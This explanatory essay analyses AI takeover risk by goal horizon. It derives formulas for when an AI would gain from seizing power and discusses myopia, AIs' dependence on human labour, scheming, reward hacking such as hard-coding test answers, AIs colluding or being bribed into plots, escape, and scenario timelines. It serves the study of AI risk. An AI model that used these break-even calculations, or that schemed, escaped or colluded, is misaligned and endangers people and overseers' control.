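# Intermediate goal horizons and the risk of AI takeover

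## What is a goal's horizon, and why might the middle of the range be the most dangerous?

An AI system's goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about the results of its actions. Horizons matter to people who worry about AI takeover, meaning AI systems disempowering humanity as a whole, because the effort and risk of seizing power come before the benefit. An AI that cares only about the present therefore has little reason to try. An AI that cares about the very distant future also has a reason to hold back, at least for now, because the power stations and chip factories that keep it running need human workers. Neither reason seems to apply to horizons in between, perhaps months to some years. The claim is that AIs with these horizons could be more dangerous than AIs with shorter or longer ones.

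Suppose three AI systems each want as much computing as possible spent on calculating the digits of pi. They differ only in how long they care about it: the next hour, the next two years or the next thousand years. Each gets the same chance to seize the world's data centres. The seizure would take six months, during which the calculation would stop, and afterwards it would run at ten times its present speed. But the struggle would also wreck the industries that make replacement chips. After six years at the higher speed, the machines would wear out and the calculation would stop for good.

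The one-hour AI gains nothing, because its hour ends long before the seizure does. The two-year AI loses six months of computing to the seizure, then gets eighteen months at tenfold speed, which gives it fifteen years' worth of computing at the old rate instead of two. The collapse comes four and a half years after its horizon ends, so it doesn't affect the AI's choice. The thousand-year AI would get sixty years' worth instead of a thousand, so it doesn't attempt the seizure.

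Most of these numbers are invented, but the lifetime of the machines is realistic. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. The example also assumes that the seizure is sure to succeed, that it ruins the chip industry, and that the AIs can't rebuild that industry themselves. The thousand-year AI has refused only this offer, and it might well accept a later one that left the factories standing.

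### Where such goals could come from

Training might accidentally give an AI a strange goal, such as wanting only digits of pi. Developers train modern AIs partly through reinforcement learning, in which they give an AI tasks, score its attempts and adjust its internal parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. It depends on behaviour, and AIs with quite different goals can behave alike while they are being scored. Developers can therefore end up with a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals they did not intend, without being able to tell from its scores.

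A misaligned AI could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. This pattern is called instrumental convergence. It is why the content of the goal (calculating pi, making paperclips, increasing a company's revenue) often matters less to the argument than its structure, including its horizon.

### Cutoffs and discount rates

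One of the two simple forms of a goal horizon is a sharp cutoff, where the AI gives full weight to everything up to some date and none to anything after it. If the cutoff is two years, the AI cares about gaining a machine in month 23 but not about losing one in month 25.

With a steady discount rate, concern for future results shrinks by the same proportion every year and never reaches zero. A result *t* years away gets the weight e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the yearly rate. At a rate of 0.5, a result one year away has 61% of the weight of the same result today, a result two years away has 37%, and a result ten years away has less than 1%. The weights over all future time add up to 1/*r*, which here is two years. The inverse of the discount rate is therefore a rough measure of the horizon and can be compared with a cutoff of the same length.

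A two-year cutoff and a discount rate of 0.5 a year match only roughly. An AI with the cutoff doesn't care at all about a disaster in year three, while the discounting AI places 37% of its total concern beyond year two. This hardly changes the pi example, where the discounting AI would value the seizure at 14.8 years' worth of computing and leaving things alone at 2. The difference would matter more if the disaster came sooner or were worse.

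### Things that are easy to mistake for a goal horizon

A goal's horizon is different from the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, publishes for leading models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines METR's measure as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR points out that it doesn't describe how long the model can run alone, and it has nothing to do with the model's goals.

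Growth in the length of tasks AIs can complete is not evidence that they care about a longer stretch of the future. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) recomputes the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, converting the time a task takes people into its difficulty for an AI. It finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models are weaker where a task calls for judgment. A highly skilled agent can easily have a short-term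 goal. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of her. However good she is, she shouldn't spend her minutes gathering resources to invest in better chess.

How far ahead an AI can plan is also separate from how far ahead its goals extend. An AI might be able to forecast decades ahead without caring what happens then. Or it might care about the next thousand years but foresee only the next few months, in which case it could destroy something it needs by mistake. Ben Edelman, discussing *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay he wrote with Boaz Barak, allowed that there might be a "middle ground" between short-term and long-term AIs. He was referring to planning style rather than goal horizon: an AI that makes no advance plan to disempower people but does so when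 it has the chance. He thought such an AI was closer to the long-term kind.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because learning algorithms measure time in steps. A step might be one word of output, one action on a computer or one finished job. A common setup multiplies the value of future reward by a factor such as 0.99 at every step, which gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps. That is under two minutes if a step takes a second and more than three months if it takes a day. An AI might also care about results up to the end of its current task, however long the task lasts. METR reports that AIs typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An AI that judged time by counting its own steps could therefore reach the end of its horizon in little calendar time, while factories and armies would still move at their usual pace. Goal horizons given in months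 or years in this discussion refer to calendar time, and it is an open question how a trained AI's own sense of time would translate.

### When seizing power is rational

A long enough horizon is only one of several things an AI would need. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists what must hold before an AI would rationally try to take over the world. The AI has to be able to make plans, its behaviour has to follow from them, it has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers have to include a takeover. It has to care about causing some outcome in the world. It also needs what Carlsmith calls an "adequate temporal horizon", meaning one long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the AI to then use its new power. For example, taking over the world wouldn't help an AI fetch someone a coffee in the next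 five minutes if the takeover took longer than that.

Even then the AI's incentives as a whole have to favour the attempt. Carlsmith breaks these into five factors:

- the value of its best peaceful option (*S*, for satisfaction);
- the value it places on the world it would control after winning (*A*, for ambition);
- its dislike of what it would have to do along the way (*I*, for inhibition);
- its chance of success (*p*);
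- its dislike of trying and failing (*F*).

He assumes that the AI weighs these roughly as expected values. Written out, the attempt is rational when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

The temporal condition sets a minimum horizon, below which power arrives too late to be useful. The horizon also affects *A*, because it determines how much of the aftermath counts. Carlsmith stresses that *A* depends on the specific takeover available. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful and flourishing kingdom may not want it if the only way to get it is to bomb it flat. He doesn't connect this point to time, but damage that arrives slowly lowers *A* only for an AI that still cares when it arrives. An AI with a shorter horizon can benefit from the takeover before the damage occurs, so there can also be a maximum horizon, above which takeover is less appealing.

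### Two hopeful arguments and the gap between them

An AI is myopic when its goal horizon is too short for it to benefit from seizing power. According to the myopia argument, such an AI has no motive to take over, however capable or misaligned it is, because it cares only about the near future and would win power too late to use it. Grace describes this as a gap in the standard case for AI risk, because danger requires long-term goals and it isn't clear that many AIs will have them.

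According to the dependence argument, an AI with long-term goals needs electricity, spare parts and new chips for as long as those goals last, and people are essential to supplying them. The AI would therefore be foolish to destroy civilization before it can do without human labour.

AI would no longer need humans once it became self-sufficient. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes self-sufficiency as AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots so that together they could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. Until then, the dependence argument has some force.

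Together, the arguments seem to cover every case, since an AI either has long-term goals or it doesn't. AI Impacts reasons this way in response to the objection that an AI might not care whether it dooms itself. It argues that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, while an AI without such goals is under less pressure to gather power.

"Long-term" has to mean a different length in each argument. A goal escapes the myopia argument if it extends far enough past a takeover for the AI to use what it gained. It falls under the dependence argument only if it extends far enough past the breakdown of the machines for the loss to outweigh that gain. A two-year goal could be long enough for the first but too short for the second, and neither argument rules this out. The band is the range of such horizons, from the shortest at which seizing power is worthwhile to the longest at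 which the later loss of civilization still doesn't outweigh the gain.

The claim that the middle of the range may be the most dangerous is an inference from several sources, none of which combines the floor with the ceiling or singles out the range between them. Carlsmith contributed the floor and the observation that a damaged world is worth less to whoever takes it, Grace tied danger to long-term goals, and AI Impacts made the argument from dependence.

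The claim is also conditional. If a takeover took longer than the machines could last without people, the band might be empty. If a takeover left the economy intact, or if AIs were already self-sufficient, the band would have no upper edge, and an AI with a thousand-year horizon would have as much reason to act as one with a two-year horizon. So the middle of the range is the most dangerous part only while AIs could defeat humanity but couldn't replace it. Even inside the band, an AI's motive isn't necessarily sufficient, because a poor chance of success or a good peaceful option can still reverse Carlsmith's inequality.

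Ordinary economic demand seems to favour goals in the middle of the range. Classic accounts of AI risk often assume an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe, and Carlsmith calls their reasoning about horizons a weak point. In a later essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sees no strong commercial case for AIs with unbounded horizons and expects many useful tasks to be short, but he does expect demand for some longer ones, such as helping a company grow over the next five years. Grace likewise notes that people have goals years in advance but rarely a hundred years, which might limit the incentive to train AIs with very long-term goals. This may be a good reason to doubt, as she does, that AIs will want to take over the universe. But if the goals of AIs come to resemble the jobs people pay for, the longest will run for a few years, which may be long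 enough for power to be useful and too short for the loss of the chip factories to matter.

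## Why would a short horizon keep an AI from seizing power, and where does that protection end?

The myopia argument assumes that the AI would gain power too late to use it, but a short horizon also weakens the AI's motive to prepare for a takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a long horizon makes it easier to justify steps that sacrifice something now for a later benefit, such as behaving well for months so that the developers will release the AI. A myopic AI is "on a much tighter schedule", so it has little reason to deceive people or stockpile money unless the benefit comes quickly. Carlsmith also thinks it would be more likely to give up power once it had finished using it.

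He expects myopia to help, though he sees two problems with relying on it. There is demand for AIs that can do long jobs, and developers have limited control over what an AI ends up wanting. But the length of a goal is a coarse property, which may be easier to instil or check than most others.

The AIs that fit the argument best are reward-seekers, which want a high score for its own sake and usually care only about their current episode. An episode is the stretch of behaviour and consequences to which a training update responds. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to handle misaligned AIs, gives several reasons why such AIs are easier to manage. Taking over the world is hard to do in a few actions. Two copies of a reward-seeker have different goals, because each wants reward for its own episode, and one would readily inform on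 the other for more reward. They also can't wait until nobody is able to stop them, since the current episode is their only chance, so they are likely to grab what they can while people can still notice.

### When the opportunity comes too late

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a case in which no AI can take over, or seize control of the process that assigns rewards, for at least six months. A reward-seeker whose episode is shorter than that has no reason to attempt a takeover or to help other AIs prepare one. If it found evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover, it would tell people if doing so would earn it more reward. By contrast, a schemer, meaning an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals, would aim for takeover from the start and might plant weaknesses in its developer's software for later use.

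The other case involves a beyond-episode goal, one concerned with outcomes later than any that training responds to. The AI's episodes last ten minutes, but it wants to collect gold coins over the next six months, and it can't escape or take over for at least a year. Carlsmith concludes that it has no reason to scheme for that opportunity either, because it is "not patient enough". Its six-month horizon is about 26,000 times as long as an episode but still too short. The protection depends on the AI's horizon ending before its first real opportunity, regardless of how long the episode is.

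That opportunity can be further off than it looks. Writing in 2023, Carlsmith imagines a future model, GPT-6, whose developer keeps it securely contained. GPT-7 follows a year later, and GPT-8, which could escape, a year after that. GPT-6 would gain from waiting only if it cared about events two years away and GPT-8 had a goal close to its own.

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman expect most of the power of AI to come from systems with short-term goals, such as winning a chess game, designing a bridge or picking the shares that will rise most by next week. They argue that people equipped with such systems could hold their own against a rogue AI with long-term goals, because extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer and the world gets harder to predict. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead and then lose their advantage, and Barak and Edelman expect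 much the same of business and political strategy. On their view, a misaligned AI with long-term goals would have to outdo people who had short-term AIs on their side in order to take over.

Part of their evidence is that, in Swedish army entrance tests, men who became engineers, doctors or lawyers scored higher than men who became chief executives or politicians. This evidence is weaker than it looks because firms also choose chief executives for many traits the tests don't measure, which would lower the average score even if intelligence helped a great deal in the job.

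The argument is also weaker against a quick takeover than a slow one. An AI doesn't need a better ten-year forecast than anyone else if it can win within months by being better at hacking and engineering, skills at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel. They count a goal as long-term if its horizon is similar to that of taking over the world, so a two-year goal is short-term if a takeover needs ten years and long-term if it needs one. Their examples leave out such intermediate goals, going from next week to the next decade.

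### Working out the lower edge

For an AI with a sharp cutoff, the shortest horizon in the band equals the wait for an opportunity, plus the time the seizure takes, plus the time needed afterwards to make up for what the AI lost along the way.

The third period depends on how useful the power is. In the pi example the calculation stops for six months and then runs ten times as fast. More generally, suppose that the AI's work stops for a time *T* during the seizure and afterwards goes *k* times as fast, and that the attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. An AI with a time *x* left before its cutoff gets *x* by working peacefully and, on average, *pk*(*x* − *T*) by seizing power. The two are equal when

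*x* = *pkT*/(*pk* − 1),

which leaves *T*/(*pk* − 1) after the seizure to break even.

If success is certain and the gain is tenfold, an AI that takes six months to seize power needs only another 20 days afterward to make the seizure worthwhile. If the chance of success is one in five, *pk* is 2 and the AI needs another six months, or a year in all. At a *pk* of 1.2 it needs another two and a half years, and at 1 or below no horizon is long enough. An AI that disliked the violence involved, or feared what people would do to it if it failed, would need longer still. The time spent enjoying the result is therefore a small part of the required horizon when power is very useful to the AI, and most of it when power is only slightly useful.

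An AI with a steady discount rate can seize power at a shorter horizon than an AI with a cutoff, because it gives some weight to even very distant outcomes. If the gains last, it prefers the seizure when its horizon, the inverse of its discount rate, is longer than *T*/ln(*pk*), where ln is the natural logarithm. If a six-month seizure is sure to succeed and brings a tenfold gain, the threshold is 2.6 months, compared with 6.7 months for an AI with a cutoff. The wait for the opportunity doesn't affect this threshold, because it reduces the value of seizing power and of not seizing it by the same proportion.

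This matters for the coin collector because Carlsmith allows that it might discount the future instead of having a cutoff. At a discount rate of 2 a year, which corresponds to a six-month horizon, a coin collected a year from now still has 14% of the weight of a coin collected today. Whether the AI would prepare for its escape then depends on how much it would have to give up now to do so. With a strict cutoff, it wouldn't prepare even if it had to give up nothing.

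Cutoffs come in two kinds as well. An AI might care about everything up to a fixed date, or it might always care about the next six months, whatever the date. In the second case, the coin collector won't prepare for an opportunity a year off. But if it is still running with the same goal when the opportunity arrives, it may find a seizure that takes two months worthwhile. This kind of cutoff therefore protects people from takeovers that need long preparation, but not from quick ones. Carlsmith discusses AIs that don't plan against people during training but pursue a takeover later, perhaps because they have gained new options. He worries about them less than about schemers, since they don't fake good behaviour in tests or sabotage safety work in advance.

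### How long would a takeover take?

Nobody knows how long the seizure itself would take. The published figures come from scenarios, which their writers offer as illustrations.

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, has the most detailed dates. In its darker ending, an American company starts using a misaligned AI called Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By December the AI could attempt an open coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through politics and persuasion instead. That month is probably the last in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. The AIs wait until mid-2030, when robots have filled much of the world with factories, to kill almost everyone with engineered diseases. The takeover therefore comes about a month after Agent-5's arrival if it is dated to the first risky chance at a coup, and more than two and a half years after if it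 is dated to the end of human resistance.

Agent-5 and its successor wait because waiting improves their odds and their goals allow it. An AI with a one-year horizon couldn't wait until 2030, so it would have to choose between a risky coup and none. By the formula above, a tenfold gain makes even a one-in-five chance worth taking for an AI whose horizon is more than twice as long as the seizure would take. AIs with horizons near the lower edge would therefore tend to move early and at poor odds, giving people a better chance of defeating the attempt.

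*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a story that lasts about two years from when AIs can operate a computer, including the time needed to develop the superintelligence that takes over. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, an AI research assistant far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. It then gathers resources and influence until it can confidently overpower humanity. The report doesn't state how long this second stage takes, and it calls this particular scenario quite unlikely.

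The range therefore runs from a month or two to about two and a half years. At the upper end, much of the time goes to developing the AI or waiting for better odds. All three scenarios assume an AI far beyond human ability. A weaker one would need longer and might never succeed.

They may also assume too little resistance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only one side in the scenario gets AI superpowers. If both sides had them, he argues, killing everyone with engineered diseases would be far from certain. A critic replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that the defensive technology would itself come from AIs, and that in the scenario all the best AIs are allied, so they could fail to build any defence that stood in their way, or build it badly. The critic thinks Buterin's argument requires a world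 with many more independent powers. If there are such powers, seizures will take longer and fail more often, and the lower edge will be higher.

### Why the edge moves

Carlsmith noted in 2021 that the time spans "short enough to be safe" can change if AIs can do more in them. Faster AI progress shortens every part of the sum. The first opportunity comes sooner, which is why he adds to the coin example that the necessary timescales might shrink rapidly if AI is advancing fast. More capable AIs also need less time to win, and they can probably make better use of what they win, so they break even earlier.

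An AI with a one-year horizon could thus go from harmless to dangerous without any change in its goals. Suppose a developer tests such an AI when a takeover would take three years, and correctly concludes that its horizon is too short to motivate one. Two years later, a takeover might take only six months, and that conclusion would no longer hold. A measurement of an AI's horizon is therefore reassuring only alongside an estimate of how long a takeover would take at the time, which is much harder to keep up to date.

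Fast progress could have the opposite effect on an AI that counts time in its own steps. In AI 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, and a year passes inside their organisation every week. If one of them had a two-year horizon measured in that time, it would not care about anything more than two calendar weeks away. But this limit might not be dependable. Carlsmith mentions that an AI could find ways to stop and restart its own clock, in which case its deadline might never arrive.

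### Goals that are longer or more dangerous than they look

The argument works only if the AI's concern ends when it seems to, and a short task is poor evidence that it does. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about the reward for some piece of its behaviour and wants the number recording it in a database never to be edited. The task might take ten minutes, but the AI would have a reason to gain power and keep it indefinitely, because someone could edit the number at any time. He warns that developers could create such a goal by accident if they retroactively changed the rewards for old episodes, since this would favour AIs that protect the record afterwards.

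Force can also be the best way to achieve a short-term goal. Redwood Research calls this "outcome enforcement" and argues that once an AI is capable enough, taking over may be the most reliable way to get even something minor. If a takeover required many reward-seekers to work together, Redwood expects they would find a way to do so despite their selfishness. In terms of the lower edge, this happens when seizing power takes less time than the task.

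How soon that could happen depends on the downsides of a takeover as well as its speed. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of space and time with one that wants between three and five by 5 pm today. The second can get more than 99% of what it wants without a destructive grab for power. He thinks stories in which an AI conquers the galaxy to check and recheck such a modest result make most sense if it faces no obstacles. A short horizon therefore still offers some protection when an AI could win in time, as long as fighting has some downside for it. This protection comes more from the AI's limited ambition than from its deadline.

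Smaller seizures of power need much less time than a takeover. Carlsmith's six-month case groups takeover with seizing control of the reward process, but the two could become possible at very different dates. Redwood Research reports that current AIs routinely take unintended shortcuts to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into their code. These shortcuts don't give an AI control of the whole reward process, but they show that it can interfere with how people judge its work within a single task. Escaping onto outside computers could also be easy while takeover remained hard, and Carlsmith thinks some AIs might be satisfied with "a brief flurry of post-escape activity". Each of these smaller seizures has its own minimum horizon, perhaps hours or days, below which an AI would have little reason to attempt it.

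An AI that seizes control of its reward process has to stop people from correcting it until the episode ends, so a small seizure becomes harder to keep small as the episode gets longer. In a ten-minute episode, people may not even notice. In a year-long one, the AI would have to deceive or resist its developers for months while they controlled its power supply, and the surest way to do that might be to disempower them. Carlsmith therefore warns that a limited episode is less reassuring the longer it lasts, and that developers who want AIs for long jobs may well train them on very long episodes.

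Finally, an AI can help with a takeover that it doesn't want. A reward-seeker that would report a plot for a little extra reward would also join it for more reward, as long as that reward arrived before its episode ended. Redwood Research counts this among the main dangers of such AIs, because they are so easily satisfied that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over.

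Some AIs might help with a takeover without being offered anything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the speculative possibility that AIs with somewhat longer horizons would act like schemers because they expect future AIs to take over and reward those that helped. Carlsmith describes an odder case in which a fully myopic AI comes to suspect that it is in a simulation run by AIs that have already taken over and will soon reward it for taking their side. He notes that this depends on controversial philosophical assumptions and on the AI reaching some very specific conclusions. An ordinary bribe requires only one AI or person with a longer horizon and a way to deliver the reward.

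## Why would needing people restrain an AI, and how far ahead must it care?

Dependence on people may still restrain an AI whose goal horizon is long enough for it to gain from a takeover, because people do almost all of the work that keeps its computers running.

AI Impacts directed this argument at a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which an AI strikes without warning and kills everyone on Earth within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. After such a strike, nobody would run the power stations or make spare parts or new processors. Processors depend on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step, scattered around the world. Much of what those companies know exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to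 copy it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a broader version of the argument in an earlier essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that nobody can control the world without labour, infrastructure and raw materials, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Few robots, if any, could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

Replying to readers, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers at computers, trying to build an army in secret. It would need permits for its factories, and the officials issuing them would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would figure out what they were building, and some would report it. If the AI built on a deserted island instead, it would first need ports and airports, which might take years. Lee's argument is therefore about whether an AI could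 win, as well as whether it could survive after winning.

### What self-sufficiency requires

Whether AIs are self-sufficient by Cotra's definition depends on which jobs they have taken over as well as on what they can do. AIs that know how to run power stations might not qualify while people still run the stations.

Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and replace whatever wears out. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources. To keep growing, they would need new technology to get around shortages, and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

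The dependence argument requires less than this. An AI that wants fifty more years of pi digits has to keep its machines running for fifty years, but it doesn't have to multiply.

### When might AIs stop needing people?

Cotra thinks self-sufficiency within ten years is more likely than not. In the Asterisk interview, Lee called her timeline pretty unlikely. He gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance of never happening, with a median of 50 years.

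Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about physical work. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary intelligence within ten years, but he expects them to lack suitable bodies. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for today's robots than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were.

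Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, offers evidence for her view. Human operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better than that. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker where Binder works, reports that the largest AI models for robotic manipulation train on about 1% of the computing used for leading models in other fields. They lack data, but that could change quickly as more robots go to work. This is good evidence that a clever controller could do a lot with crude hands, but weaker evidence that such hands could do every job in a chip factory.

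Lee is at least as worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. Even with a prototype that could do everything a person can, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Six years before the interview, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. The savings depend on the robot lasting well beyond six weeks without expensive repairs, which Lee doubts.

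They also disagree about tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. In replies on Understanding AI, he adds that this knowledge is scattered across an industry in small pieces, and that a company would get suspicious if a stranger began asking its staff oddly specific questions. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at trial and error to learn the rest. Cotra's answer seems stronger for AIs that companies have installed in their own factories, and Lee's for an AI trying to learn the trade from outside.

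AIs could also become self-sufficient gradually. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and she asked Lee whether thousands, working alongside millions of robots, might eventually be enough. These people could be unskilled, wearing head cameras and taking directions from an AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people because the jobs are so spread out. For example, if the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, they need someone there.

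Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good reply to the worry that a few hard-to-automate tasks would hold back growth. But an economy twenty times as large would still stop without the people doing those tasks.

Cotra's and Lee's dates are personal judgments, not based on a detailed count of the jobs involved. Cotra would like someone to make that count and track it over time. Binder estimates that even with AIs that can do all the thinking people do, the economy would need several years to double its output, and electricity generation would need about four. So there could well be some years when AIs are clever enough to defeat humanity but don't have the machines to replace it.

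### The period the AI has to care about

During those years, needing people restrains an AI only if it cares about the time when the losses would arrive. That time depends on how long the computers would keep running after people stopped maintaining them.

A data centre could lose power within hours of a blackout. According to Practical Engineering (2022), an educational site about infrastructure, most telecommunications facilities have batteries that last 4 to 8 hours, and data centres often have generators, which work until they run out of fuel. The grid itself might last longer, but gas and coal plants need a constant supply of fuel, as Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* explains. A University of Maryland lecture that draws on the journalist Alan Weisman's work estimates that the power would typically go off within weeks to months of people disappearing. Nuclear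 plants would fail sooner, since their cooling systems would probably stop within days, but a large structure such as the Hoover Dam might run for years.

These estimates assume that nothing replaces the missing people. An AI that controlled the grid could cut off homes and factories, save the fuel for its data centres, and connect them to dams and solar farms. Its computing would then last until it ran out of spare parts or its processors failed, which AI Impacts estimates takes five to seven years. The AI could extend this by hoarding chips and using only some of them at a time. The plausible range is therefore from a few weeks, for an AI that has prepared nothing, to about seven years or somewhat longer, for one that has prepared well. The lower figures look unlikely for an AI capable enough to defeat humanity.

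An AI's horizon also affects which people it needs. Keeping a data centre running for the next two years takes power station crews, fuel suppliers and repair staff, but not chip engineers in Taiwan. Cotra guesses that sustaining the whole AI population would take tens of millions of people. An AI with a two-year goal could probably manage with far fewer.

Even a very long horizon won't restrain an AI whose goal doesn't require working computers. Suppose an AI wants factories and cars to emit as little carbon dioxide as possible over the next thousand years. Killing everyone would achieve that almost completely, even if the AI shut down a month later. The dependence argument applies to goals that take continued work, such as calculating pi, making things or running a company.

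### Where the upper edge falls

An AI can care about the breakdown and still not be deterred by it. In the pi example, an AI with a ten-year horizon would care that the calculation stopped for good after six and a half years, but it would seize power anyway because it would get sixty years' worth of computing instead of ten.

The upper edge is the horizon at which the later loss exactly cancels the gain. As in the formula for the lower edge, *p* is the chance of success and *k* is how many times faster the AI's work goes afterwards. Suppose also that the machines last for a time *L* after the seizure. An AI that still cares when they fail gets *pkL* on average from the attempt, however much longer its horizon is. By working peacefully it gets *x*, the length of its horizon. The two are equal when

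*x* = *pkL*.

In the pi example this is 60 years. An AI with a fifty-year horizon would therefore go ahead with the seizure, even though it would then have no computing for more than forty years.

The table gives the upper edge for an AI with a sharp cutoff when the seizure takes six months.

| How long the machines last after the seizure | Upper edge if *pk* = 2 | Upper edge if *pk* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
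| 1 month | none: never worthwhile | 10 months |
| 3 months | none: never worthwhile | 2½ years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| 6 years | 12 years | 60 years |

Where the table has no edge, the machines fail before the AI has recovered the six months it lost, so the seizure isn't worthwhile at any horizon. For an AI with a steady discount rate, the upper edge is slightly lower when the gain is large, at about 56 years in the pi example. The difference grows as the gain shrinks. With machines that last six years and a *pk* of 2, the upper edge is about 8 years instead of 12, because the discounting AI gives some weight to all the time after the breakdown.

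The size of the gain matters as much as the lifetime of the machines. An AI with a tiny share of the world's computing might gain a thousandfold by seizing the rest, which would put the upper edge at 6,000 years if the machines last six. So the need for replacement chips, by itself, might restrain only AIs with extremely long horizons. All of these figures are for a choice between seizing power now and never seizing it. An AI that could wait for a less destructive opportunity might decline to seize power now even if its horizon were much shorter.

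### Could the AI rebuild afterwards?

An AI doesn't have to be self-sufficient when it strikes if it expects to become so before its machines fail. It would inherit every warehouse, solar panel and robot, the factories and their manuals, and all the electricity. One reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it overlooked obvious precautions, and suggested asking what a person with as much influence as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. An AI with that influence could, for example, order spare chips and invest in robots years in advance.

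AI Impacts answers that an AI with no experience running a chip factory would be gambling its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't solve this, because most people already have excellent hands and still have to learn each skill. Lee similarly argues that a million AIs could design a rocket much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation only works if its simplifying assumptions are right, and checking them requires a physical test.

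These replies make rebuilding look uncertain, but an AI with a very long horizon might accept poor odds. Suppose the thousand-year AI in the pi example has a one-in-five chance of restoring the chip industry, and that this would take a century in which no computing happens. The seizure is then worth about 1,850 years of computing on average, compared with 1,000 for leaving things alone. With these numbers, only an AI with a horizon between 60 and about 150 years would refuse. An AI with a longer horizon would accept the century's delay because it also values the many years of computing that could follow.

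If the odds of rebuilding are that good, the difficulty of rebuilding doesn't restrain the thousand-year AI. It would hold back only if it were much more cautious than this calculation assumes or could get better odds by waiting.

### Taking over without killing the workers

The dependence argument applies most directly to extinction, and takeover doesn't require extinction. Cotra thinks AIs might plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, possibly in secret. The writer Gregory Stock goes further, arguing in Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* that an AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful.

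Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average but has only about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Most of its reasons for thinking people would survive don't involve AIs needing them, such as that many AIs would probably care at least slightly about keeping people alive. But it adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period.

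It also notes that weaker AIs are more likely to kill large numbers of people, because they would find it harder to secure their victory without doing so. This makes AIs in the band more worrying, since they may have to act before they are strong enough to take control without causing much destruction.

If the workers stayed at their jobs, the upper edge could disappear. Suppose a six-month seizure is sure to succeed and the economy survives, but frightened people work badly, so the AI gets only 1.5 times as much as before. By the earlier formula for the lower edge, the seizure would be worthwhile for any AI with a horizon longer than a year and a half, even a thousand years. Needing people would then stop an AI from killing them but not from ruling them.

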